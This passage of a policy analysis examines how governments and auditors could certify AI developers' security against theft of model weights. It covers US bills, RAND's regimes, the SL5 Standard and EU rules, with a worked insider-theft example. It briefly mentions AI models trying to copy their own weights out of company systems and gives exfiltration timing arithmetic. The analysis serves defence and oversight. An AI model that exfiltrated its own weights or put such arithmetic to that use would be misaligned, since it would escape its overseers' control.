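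The department also has to weigh the benefits of any requirement against its costs, including slower AI development. It must consider national security and US technological leadership as well as its own interests, which matters because much of the harm from stolen weights could fall outside the department. The costs are easier to estimate than the benefits, because a developer can calculate what a month's delay would cost it, but nobody knows how likely a theft is or how much a particular measure would reduce the risk. If officials give more weight to the numbers they can document, they will tend to choose weaker requirements.

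Section 1513 requires the department to put the requirements into contracts, but it doesn't require outside assessment or set a penalty for failure. CMMC could have supplied both trained assessors and a penalty, the loss of eligibility for contracts. Because the department suspended mandatory outside assessment in July 2026, extending CMMC would now mostly extend self-assessment. The department can still write the requirements and decide who checks them after its review of CMMC, but it would then be extending a program that may soon change.

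Congress set no deadline for the framework and asked only for an update on implementation within 180 days, or by June 16, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's calculation. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won’t stop bullets* later noted that this date had passed but did not establish whether Congress had received anything. Neither the update nor a framework appears to be public. Even if the department sent the update, it could have met the requirement by reporting that work had begun.

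A companion provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), calls for a department-wide AI security policy and a report by August 31, 2026. Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* lists what the report should contain, including gaps in current practice and recommendations for additional legal authority. It also notes that an executive order of June 2026 rejected licensing AI development. That order makes a mandatory certificate for all developers unlikely under the current administration, though a certificate required only of government suppliers would be easier to reconcile with it.

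### Bills that would make developers report theft

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. The bill would require companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department to report any theft of model weights, or unauthorized access to them, within 72 hours of discovering it. The same deadline would apply to credible evidence of an attempt and to cases in which a model tries to copy its own weights out of the company's systems. The defense secretary would decide which models count as frontier models.

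The bill sets two conflicting deadlines for some security flaws. A serious vulnerability related to weight theft has a 72-hour deadline, but a vulnerability that could permit "extraction" of a model has a seven-day deadline, and the same flaw could fit both descriptions. The department would have to issue guidance within 90 days of enactment, which could resolve the conflict.

S. 4656 would require developers to report their own security incidents, but it wouldn't rate their security. The section on incident reports sets no fine for failing to report, so the department would have to rely on its ordinary remedies for breach of contract. The reports could still help a future certification scheme. Governments have little public evidence about how weight theft happens, and each report would have to include the suspected method and whether the attacker reached the weights.

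Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed a second bill in October. It would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). In 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, so several large developers might be covered, depending on whether the bill counts a contract's maximum value or the amount spent.

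These companies would have to describe their security measures and list who has access to the weights. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. CMMC requires an affirmation only once a year, but contractors must affirm that they meet a list of security requirements. An AI developer under this bill would affirm only that its description was accurate and complete, so a developer with poor security could comply by describing it honestly.

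Other proposals in Congress rely on guidance or incident reports. The House Rules Committee (2026) posted a proposed amendment that would have the department issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on insider threats. House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* includes a program for reporting AI incidents and a framework for approving models quickly. It has its own Section 1513, on autonomous weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* describes a bill that would have the NSA identify weaknesses in advanced AI systems and publish guidance against theft and sabotage. As described, none of these would grade how well a developer protects its weights.

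### RAND's study of compliance regimes

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines how the US has persuaded or forced private companies in other industries to improve their security. The RAND researchers interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and studied existing US regimes. They give the number of regimes as seven but list eight: rules for chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear plants, classified contracts, defense information on contractors' networks, federal cloud services, health records and payment cards.

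The rules on defense information are the contract clause that CMMC is based on. The study does not include Common Criteria or FIPS 140, perhaps because they certify products and its cases cover companies, facilities and services.

The researchers found that a regime needs four elements: leadership with enough authority and staff, security requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. Their cases show what happens when one is weak:

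- The electric grid had voluntary standards for years, and some companies didn't fully follow them. A 2005 law finally gave the industry's standards body the power to penalize them.
- The office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose. At one point it had 60 investigators for more than a million organizations.
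- The government went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants.
- Some of the scanning tools used to verify payment card security missed known vulnerabilities, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

The research found that regulators seldom impose penalties. They usually give a company a deadline to fix the problem and save penalties for serious or repeated violations.

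These findings concern compliance more than security. There was too little public data on how secure the regulated companies were to determine which approach protects best. The interviews also included few current employees of AI companies.

The study gets part of CMMC's history backwards by saying that the first version relied on self-assessment and the second brought in outside assessors. Its broader conclusion that self-assessment alone is not enough doesn't depend on this mistake, because audits found widespread failures among health care companies and defense contractors.

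### Three model regimes

Mitch and colleagues designed three hypothetical regimes for AI developers. The table shows how each would work and how they rated it.

| | Government standards (SAFE-AI) | Authorization for federal use (SecureAI) | Industry certification (FASSO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Developers above a threshold of computing power, by law | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Developers that volunteer |
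| What sets the tier | Computing power used in training | Sensitivity of the government's data and decisions | No tiers |
| RAND security levels | About SL3 for basic controls, SL3 to SL4 for stricter ones | SL1 to SL3, SL4 or SL5, depending on the tier | None specified, but RAND's measures are one source |
| Who checks | Government inspectors and penetration testers | An accredited private assessor | An accredited private auditor |
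| What failure costs | Fines, a halt to training or release, publicity | Loss of authorization | Loss of the certificate, publicity |
| Security achieved | High | Medium | Medium-low |
| Likelihood of compliance | High | Medium | Medium-low |
| Success at keeping burdens low | Low | Medium | High |

A fourth option, voluntary cooperation between government and industry, rates low on security and compliance but high on avoiding burdens. The researchers based these ratings on their own judgment and don't choose a best option. They consider strict government standards easier to justify if advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter approaches more suitable if the risks are smaller.

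SAFE-AI is the only one of the three with fines. In the researchers' example, a critical violation costs $10 million plus $5 million a day until the developer fixes it, with a cap of perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. A developer with $5 billion in revenue would reach that cap, $100 million, after 18 days. That is a much stronger deterrent than the $507,144 LOGZONE paid over its Navy contracts. But a developer that expected a new model to earn billions might still accept the fine, so the power to halt training would probably matter more.

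SAFE-AI's tiers depend on the number of calculations used to train a model, with the strictest requirements above 10<sup>26</sup>. That number is easy to measure but is an imperfect guide to what a thief would gain. A developer with more efficient methods could train an equally capable model below the threshold and face weaker requirements.

SecureAI has a bigger problem as a scheme for protecting weights, because the tier a developer must meet depends on how the government uses the model. A developer would need to meet only the lowest tier, equivalent to SL1 to SL3, if an agency used its model for personnel records, but would need SL5 if another agency used the same model to analyze intelligence. A thief would get the same weights in either case. The tiers make more sense for SecureAI's main purpose of stopping attackers from tampering with models the government relies on.

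The lowest tier also combines three very different levels of protection, so an agency couldn't tell whether a developer could stop only amateurs or criminal syndicates too. Developers may be unable to meet the highest tier, because SecureAI would require SL5 for all secret and top-secret data. Vincent reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on its classified networks. If SecureAI had been in force as written, the department would probably have had to waive the requirement or cancel the agreements.

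FASSO would be affected most by the weak incentives of a voluntary scheme. Developers could decline to join if its standards were strict, and a certificate would be little evidence of good security if the standards were easy to meet. FASSO's advantage is that the people who write the standards would know how AI developers work.

### Can anyone audit the SL5 Standard?

All three regimes need detailed requirements, which Mitch and colleagues mostly left for others to write. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at writing them for SL5, RAND's top security level. A nonprofit task force wrote it with help from security staff at AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

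The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a federal catalogue of controls. Many of the controls have blanks for each organization to fill in, and an overlay fills in some of them and adds guidance. For example, one control calls for entrances with two interlocking doors at places the organization chooses, and the overlay specifies every entrance to and exit from the areas that hold protected systems.

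The June 2026 update of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* contains 43 controls in ten families. They describe a network with no outside connections, in which the weights stay in small enclaves. Each enclave is in a single building and can run only tested and digitally signed software. A physical limit on bandwidth slows any attempt to copy the weights out, and nobody may be alone in a protected area.

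Data sent between buildings must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Each device needs FIPS 140-3 validation at Level 3 or higher. The task force isn't sure this is enough, and asks whether developers should instead use equipment that the NSA approves for classified information. The doubt is reasonable, because a FIPS level doesn't specify which attackers a device can stop.

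The first version of the SL5 Standard covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, specialized hardware and staff vetting. Later versions will add a mapping to Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's security level for cloud services that hold secret information. Impact Level 6 includes the government's rules for national security systems, so the standard could share many controls with the top tier under Section 1513. The task force also expects to say more about AI models that try to steal their own weights.

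An auditor could check some of the current requirements. It's easy to establish whether two encryption devices come from different suppliers or whether an entrance has interlocking doors. But nobody could certify a developer at SL5 from this version, even apart from the missing controls, because the developer makes too many of the important decisions:

- It decides which models need SL5 protection. A developer could leave out a valuable model by setting its capability threshold too high.
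- It sets the bandwidth limit, because the standard doesn't give a number. At 1 megabit per second, a thief would need about 93 days to copy out a terabyte of weights. At 100 megabits per second, the same theft would take less than a day.
- It approves its own buildings. The standard borrows its construction rules from facilities for classified intelligence, but replaces the government's approval with that of the company's chief security officer or site manager.

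The task force acknowledges the last problem and asks whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Some requirements also go beyond what anyone knows how to do. Developers must screen outside data for hidden attacks on their models, even though, by the standard's own account, the best available methods don't stop sophisticated attackers. An auditor could confirm that a developer screens its data, but not that the screening works against an OC5 operation.

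The draft has no assessors, certificate or penalty, and is not presented as a finished scheme. It is most useful now for planning, because a developer that wants to reach SL5 in 2029 has to choose its buildings and chips well before then.

NIST is writing its own overlays for AI, which may influence defense contracts more because Section 1513 directs the department to draw on NIST's publications. These overlays have been much less ambitious so far. NIST (2026) outlined one for predictive AI that assumes a security failure would have a "moderate" impact, the middle of three federal categories. Protection at that level may suit an ordinary system that predicts equipment failures, but it is much weaker than what the SL5 task force has in mind.

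### Auditors, fines and grades for audits

In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors could begin by collecting evidence, but they will start without a common definition of a pass.

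The announced deadlines don't include a grade for weight security. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that misses a deadline risks mainly its reputation and its relationship with the government. That relationship may be worth a lot to a company with large federal contracts, but it depends on political decisions unrelated to how well the company protects its weights.

The EU has the strongest penalties. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to show that they comply. Under the code, a developer defines a "security goal" naming the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version doesn't, so two developers can follow the code while preparing for quite different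 attackers.

The code sensibly exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. Developers must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, within five days, whereas S. 4656 would allow three days.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises compliance, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the law up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines aren't tied to a security grade. The code also calls for security testing, but it doesn't create a certificate that developers could show customers.

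In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of AI developers. The levels grade the audit, not the developer, and range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to detect deception by the developer. The audits would cover information security among other subjects. The proposal has no legal force, so a bad result would hurt a developer only if customers, insurers or governments acted on it.

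AVERI's levels resemble Common Criteria's EALs much more than RAND's security levels, because they measure how much confidence to place in an audit's findings. For example, an AAL-4 audit could establish with great confidence that a developer had reached only SL2.

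## Which features of these regimes would carry over to weight-security levels?

Most of the useful features would carry over to an SL3 certificate, because a private team can check the controls and attack the system about as well as a criminal group could. At SL5, only a few governments can imitate the attacker, so a certificate would have to rest on a design review, government testing, or both. Certificates at either level would need frequent renewal because AI is making attacks cheaper.

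Suppose an AI developer called Fernhill wants an SL3 certificate for its best model, whose weights take up one terabyte. It guards its production servers well, but 60 researchers can open the weight file directly on its research cluster because their debugging tools require it. Fernhill records the traffic leaving the cluster, but nobody reads the records. One researcher plans to send the file to a private cloud account at 10 megabits per second, which would take about nine days. A good assessment would find, before the researcher tried it, that this theft was possible.

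### Grade by attacker, test by attack

The precedents are Common Criteria's vulnerability analysis and the shared set of attacks that European laboratories try on smart cards.

This approach would work well at SL3. RAND already recommends that the developer show its hired attackers the system's design and code, and give them employee credentials so they can act as insiders. A certification scheme could pass or fail the developer based on the result of this test. At Fernhill, the attackers would log in as a researcher and try to send out a dummy file as large as the weights. They would probably succeed, and Fernhill would then fail certification.

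A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. RAND's lowest feasibility score covers any attack with up to a 20 percent chance of success. If an attacker had a 20 percent chance, there would be about a 50 percent chance that three independent test teams would all fail (0.8³ = 0.51) and the developer would pass with a serious weakness.

Testers can learn more from each attempt if the developer switches off some defenses first. SL3 calls for two independent security layers, each of which should hold even if the other fails. RAND recommends testing each layer separately and treating the failure of either as a failure of the whole system. Testers then don't have to spend months getting past one layer before examining the other.

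### One list of requirements

Attack tests reveal only the weaknesses that testers think of, so a scheme also needs a list of required measures. The US scheme's mandatory Protection Profiles and the 110 requirements of CMMC Level 2 are precedents for such a list. Without a shared list, Fernhill could write its own and leave out any limit on what researchers can copy.

RAND's detailed benchmark is much closer to a usable list than its summary. It defines the "general increased capacity" that SL3 requires of a security team as at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the staff, whichever is larger. It also requires employees' devices to receive critical security updates within two days.

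The benchmark also bars even authorized users from reading the weight file directly, which Fernhill allows. Fernhill's researchers could instead use a reviewed program that answers limited requests, work on an isolated network, or run any code on a server that restricts how much data can leave.

The suggested numbers for that last option conflict. RAND gives a total limit of less than 1 percent of the size of the weights per year, which for Fernhill is 10 gigabytes. But it also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher, which with perhaps 50 accounts adds up to 600 gigabytes a year. At that quota, one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take the whole file, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months. The inconsistency does little harm in an advisory document, but assessors would need one number.

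A fixed list would be premature at SL5, because the design RAND considers most robust keeps the weights of production models inside special tamper-resistant devices, and RAND knew of no existing device that could do this. A scheme could instead set the goals and require each developer to explain in writing how its design meets them.

### A scope the developer can't shrink

CMMC's scope includes any system that holds the protected information. Under the same rule, Fernhill could not exclude its research cluster from the assessment. The rule would also have to cover altered copies. RAND notes that models still perform decently with each weight compressed to four bits, so a thief could take a usable model in a much smaller file. The certification body should also decide which models are capable enough to be covered, a choice that the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* leaves to the developer.

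An SL5 scope would be wider and harder to change. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also protects research software, the data that goes into a model and the outputs that could help someone imitate it. Its rule that each weight enclave must stay in one building may make training one model across several sites infeasible. Fernhill could prepare for an SL3 assessment mostly by moving files and changing permissions, but for SL5 it would need to settle the scope before building its data centers.

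### Who assesses, and for how long

CMMC Level 3 is the best precedent for an assessor that the developer doesn't choose, because a government team does the assessment. A certification body for AI developers could assign the assessors, collect the fees itself and rotate the teams every few years. That would be easier with six developers than with tens of thousands of contractors. Fernhill could object to an assessor with a conflict of interest, but it couldn't pick a firm that never tests for insider threats.

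The assessors would need what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, calls "deep, secure access to non-public information". Their own networks should have to pass a government check, as under CMMC. At SL5, some assessors would probably have to be government employees.

FIPS 140-3 certificates normally last five years and CMMC certificates three. Both periods are too long for systems that change every week. One year would be more suitable at SL3. A new data center or a new way to read the weights should also trigger a reassessment.

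If Fernhill passed and then installed a debugging tool that opens the weight file directly, almost three years could go by on CMMC's schedule before an outsider noticed. RAND's SL4 benchmark partly addresses this with software that sits beside the weights and continually tries to copy itself to the internet. An SL3 scheme could adopt this early and send the results to the assessor. At SL5, assessors could follow changes more closely, because the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires testing and a digital signature for every program that touches the weights.

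Fernhill would also have to declare that it had found every copy. A knowingly false declaration should carry a penalty like those under the False Claims Act, even if no government money is involved. The penalty should apply to lies, not break-ins, because a developer fined for every intrusion would have a reason to stop looking for them. The same rule would suit SL5, but employees there might need a cleared official to report to when a violation involves secret information.

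### What the public should see

Common Criteria schemes normally publish the Security Target, while the Defense Department doesn't publish a list of companies with CMMC certificates. An SL3 scheme should be closer to Common Criteria. It could publish the scope, the type of attacker, the date of the tests and any exceptions, and keep the network diagrams and the full test report secret. If Fernhill failed, announcing it immediately would help thieves, so the certification body might give Fernhill 90 days to make repairs before announcing the failure.

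RAND recommends treating details of the security system as sensitive from SL4 upward, and at SL5 even the location of a protected building could help a spy. The public would therefore see less of the evidence at the level where the stakes are highest, so the assessor's independence matters more there.

### Six certificates for Fernhill

The table shows what Fernhill could obtain under rules modeled on each regime, assuming that any outside assessor is honest and competent.

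| Rules | Wording of the certificate | Would the assessment reveal the insider risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria with Fernhill's own Security Target | "Weight server 3.2, EAL4+" | No. Fernhill includes only its production servers and assumes that authorized users are honest |
| Common Criteria with a mandatory profile | "Weight server 3.2 conforms to the Weight Server Profile" | Only if the profile covers copying by authorized users and the research cluster runs the same product |
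| FIPS 140-3 | "Key module, Level 3" | No. The module correctly decrypts the file for a researcher who has permission |
| CMMC Level 2, self-assessed | None, only a "Level 2 (Self)" status with 110 points | Probably not. Fernhill would have to notice and report its own mistake |
| CMMC Level 2, assessed by a C3PAO | "Level 2 (C3PAO), production and research systems" | Partly. The assessor would probably notice that nobody reads the traffic records, but wouldn't try to copy the file |
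| A combined SL3 scheme | "SL3 (2026), all copies of the model, outsider and insider tests passed, valid for one year" | Probably. The testers would attempt the theft from a researcher's account, and Fernhill would get the certificate only after fixing the problem |

Fernhill could hold both of the Common Criteria certificates and the FIPS certificate at once, and the researcher could still take the weights.

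### Who could test a system at SL5?

No private testing company could match the staff and budget of an OC5 operation. The most capable states also maintain stocks of unpublished software flaws and use them against many targets. As RAND points out, this makes each additional attack much cheaper for them than for someone starting from nothing. They can also extort employees, which a testing company can't legally do. If a private team attacked an SL5 system for three months and failed, that would be good evidence that the system can resist criminals but weak evidence that it can resist an OC5 operation.

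A design review avoids some of this by assuming that the attacker has already partly succeeded. SL5 calls for eight independent security layers. For each layer, reviewers could assume that the other seven had failed and ask whether it would still protect the weights. Private testers could help with many of these smaller questions. For example, they could take full control of a server that holds the weights and try to get data past the physical limit on its outgoing connection.

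Reviewers can find some weaknesses with arithmetic. RAND would allow up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated SL5 network if several people approve each transfer. At that rate, a one-terabyte weight file would take 20 months to leave. But in its advice on limits at SL3, RAND tells developers to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, since a thief could compress the weights or take only some of them. At 100 gigabytes, the useful part could leave in two months, and an OC5 operation can last for years. The limit would therefore only slow the theft, and preventing it would depend on the people who approve the transfers.

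Design reviews can also miss weaknesses. Encryption devices from two suppliers might contain the same faulty chip, so layers that look independent could fail together. Reviewers can't plan for attack techniques they have never heard of, and RAND expects capable states to have some. They also can't rule out that an employee works for a foreign intelligence service. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes its vetting as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leaves open whether that is enough.

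Government testers could fill part of this gap. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems. The NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead them, using unpublished flaws, physical break-ins, deception and insider credentials. Developers would have to fix critical problems quickly. Nevo was also the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, so this isn't an independent endorsement of the levels.

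It is unclear whether the government has enough people for such exercises. Most of the public evidence is about military red teams, which attack the Defense Department's own networks to test them, and it is discouraging:

- In its report for fiscal year 2018, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, warned that tests with an unrealistic attacker could give defenders a "false sense of confidence". MeriTalk quotes the same report on the gap between the red teams and advanced attackers.
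- In fiscal year 2021, the office funded 45 assessments by its red teams. According to Breaking Defense (2022), it described the department's red teams as "stretched thin" and without the resources to routinely imitate sophisticated attacks by near-peer states.
- In fiscal year 2022, DOT&E still considered the department's ability to test against imitations of state attackers limited, because of persistent shortages of resources and staff.
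- For fiscal year 2025, DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* again asks for more trained testers, including people with expertise in cloud systems and AI. A test of an AI developer would require both.

Quarterly tests of six developers would mean 24 exercises a year, more than half as many as the assessments DOT&E funded in 2021, and each would probably be larger than those assessments. DOT&E has also shrunk. GAO found that changes in May 2025 reduced its capacity to oversee the testing of 173 weapon systems, although the changes mainly affected overseers, not hackers.

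The government has plenty of cyber staff in general. GAO counted about 61,000 military and civilian personnel in cyberspace operations, spread over almost 440 organizations. But many of them defend or run networks, and those who can attack like a major power already have other work. The public reports suggest that the government would have to train new testers for SL5 or take people away from other missions. They don't show that SL5 testing is impossible, because they contain little about the CIA's or NSA's own hackers.

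The NSA already has some contact with developers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency has a key role in a voluntary government program for testing AI models. The program doesn't test developers' security, but it could help the agency learn how developers work.

Intelligence agencies would also have mixed motives. If an agency used a secret software flaw in a test, the developer would want to fix it, and the agency could lose a tool it uses abroad. The agency might therefore hold back its best methods without telling the developer. Developers might also be wary of the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes an NSA effort that in some ways resembles "a secret regulatory regime". A separate testing unit, barred from sharing what it learned with the rest of the agency, would reassure developers,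 but the agency might still withhold its best methods.

An accurate SL5 certificate would therefore describe the evidence behind it. It could state that reviewers had examined each layer and that a government team had attempted certain kinds of attack, without guaranteeing that the system would stop an OC5 operation. RAND considers government accreditation unnecessary for the protection it recommends at SL5. That may suit guidance, but a certificate without an outside accreditor would amount to a self-assessment.

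### What happens when attacks get cheaper?

A security level based on how much effort an attack takes can lose its meaning even if the developer changes nothing. HAWK is a good example of how quickly that effort can fall. It is a digital signature scheme, a method of checking that a message is authentic, and was designed to resist future quantum computers. Its designers included researchers in Leiden and at a Dutch research institute, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

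HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack on it in 60 hours for about $100,000. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this type of cryptography, and mostly helped the model organize its work.

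The attack uses a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. For the smallest version, it reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) puts the expected running time at about three hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, which removes much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

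Nobody had deployed HAWK, and this kind of review is meant to find flaws before deployment. Such failures also predate AI. An earlier candidate called SIKE was broken by an attack that took an hour on a laptop. But an assessor who had treated two years of expert review as strong evidence of HAWK's security would have been badly wrong.

The HAWK attack also doesn't fit RAND's attacker classes. One person working for less than a week is well within OC2, which allows a single professional several weeks. But the attack cost ten times OC2's budget of $10,000, so by budget it belongs in OC3, which describes ten experienced professionals. People, time and money increase together in these classes, but AI lets an attacker with money do without most of the people. If the same work later cost a tenth as much, it would fit entirely within OC2.

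Prices matter because attackers don't always need the best model. Johnson (2026) reports in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers are increasingly concerned about cheaper, more efficient models.

Suppose Fernhill fixes its research cluster and earns SL3 in 2026, which implies that ten skilled people with $1 million would probably fail to steal the weights. By 2028, the same budget might buy an attack that once took an OC4 operation. If the certification body keeps its requirements the same, SL3 will gradually come to mean protection against weaker attackers. If it keeps the attacker's budget the same and tightens the requirements, Fernhill could lose its certificate without having done anything wrong.

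Tightening a level's requirements as attacks improve is better than leaving them fixed, because buyers care whether the weights are safe now. A year on the label, as in "SL3 (2026)", would show buyers which certificates are old. Someone would also have to keep updating the list of attacker capabilities, as smart card laboratories do with their shared list of attacks. RAND's feasibility scores were estimates for 2024, and RAND expected some to change substantially.

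Protection that relies on nobody finding a flaw in complicated software could weaken quickly. Physical limits on outgoing data should last longer, because a cable that can carry only a little data limits an AI attacker as much as a human one. An SL3 scheme could therefore require such limits, which RAND doesn't make mandatory until SL4.

Assessors can use AI to find flaws too, but they will have to check the results. In the same project, Anthropic's model took a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. A certification body that received dozens of such reports would need a rule for deciding which certificates to suspend while it checked the reports.

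### Should anyone certify weight security yet?

Critics could reasonably object that the standards are too immature. RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for an enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but FIPS 140-3 has only four levels, so no laboratory could certify one. Making the current lists binding would lock in mistakes like this. The objection is persuasive for SL5, where experts disagree about whether protection is possible at all, but weaker for SL3, where they disagree mainly about details. A year of trial assessments with no public grades would probably expose most of the vague or impossible requirements at SL3 before contracts depended on them.

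Certification could also take time away from security work. RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework can draw attention away from an organization's specific needs. Fernhill's engineers might spend months collecting evidence about door locks while the research cluster stayed open. One company reported spending 3,600 hours on a defense assessment, which would be about 7.5 percent of a year's work for a 24-person security team. That is a lot of time, but it is reasonable if the assessment finds a problem as serious as Fernhill's. Assessors could reduce it by accepting logs and test reports that the team already produces.

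The burden on researchers may be larger, because many existing debugging tools need full access to the weights and would break RAND's SL3 rules. But that burden comes from the security measures, so a developer that wanted to stop insiders would face it even without a certificate.

Finally, there may be too few developers to support a market for assessors. If six developers each needed a ten-person team for three months a year, the industry would need the equivalent of 15 full-time assessors. That is too little work for several competing firms, but it could support one permanent team, funded by a levy on all the developers. The team could test banks or cloud providers when it had no AI developer to assess. However, one team's blind spots would affect every certificate, and the team might become too friendly with the companies it sees every year. A second team, perhaps from an allied government,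 could repeat one assessment a year and publish whether it reached the same grade.
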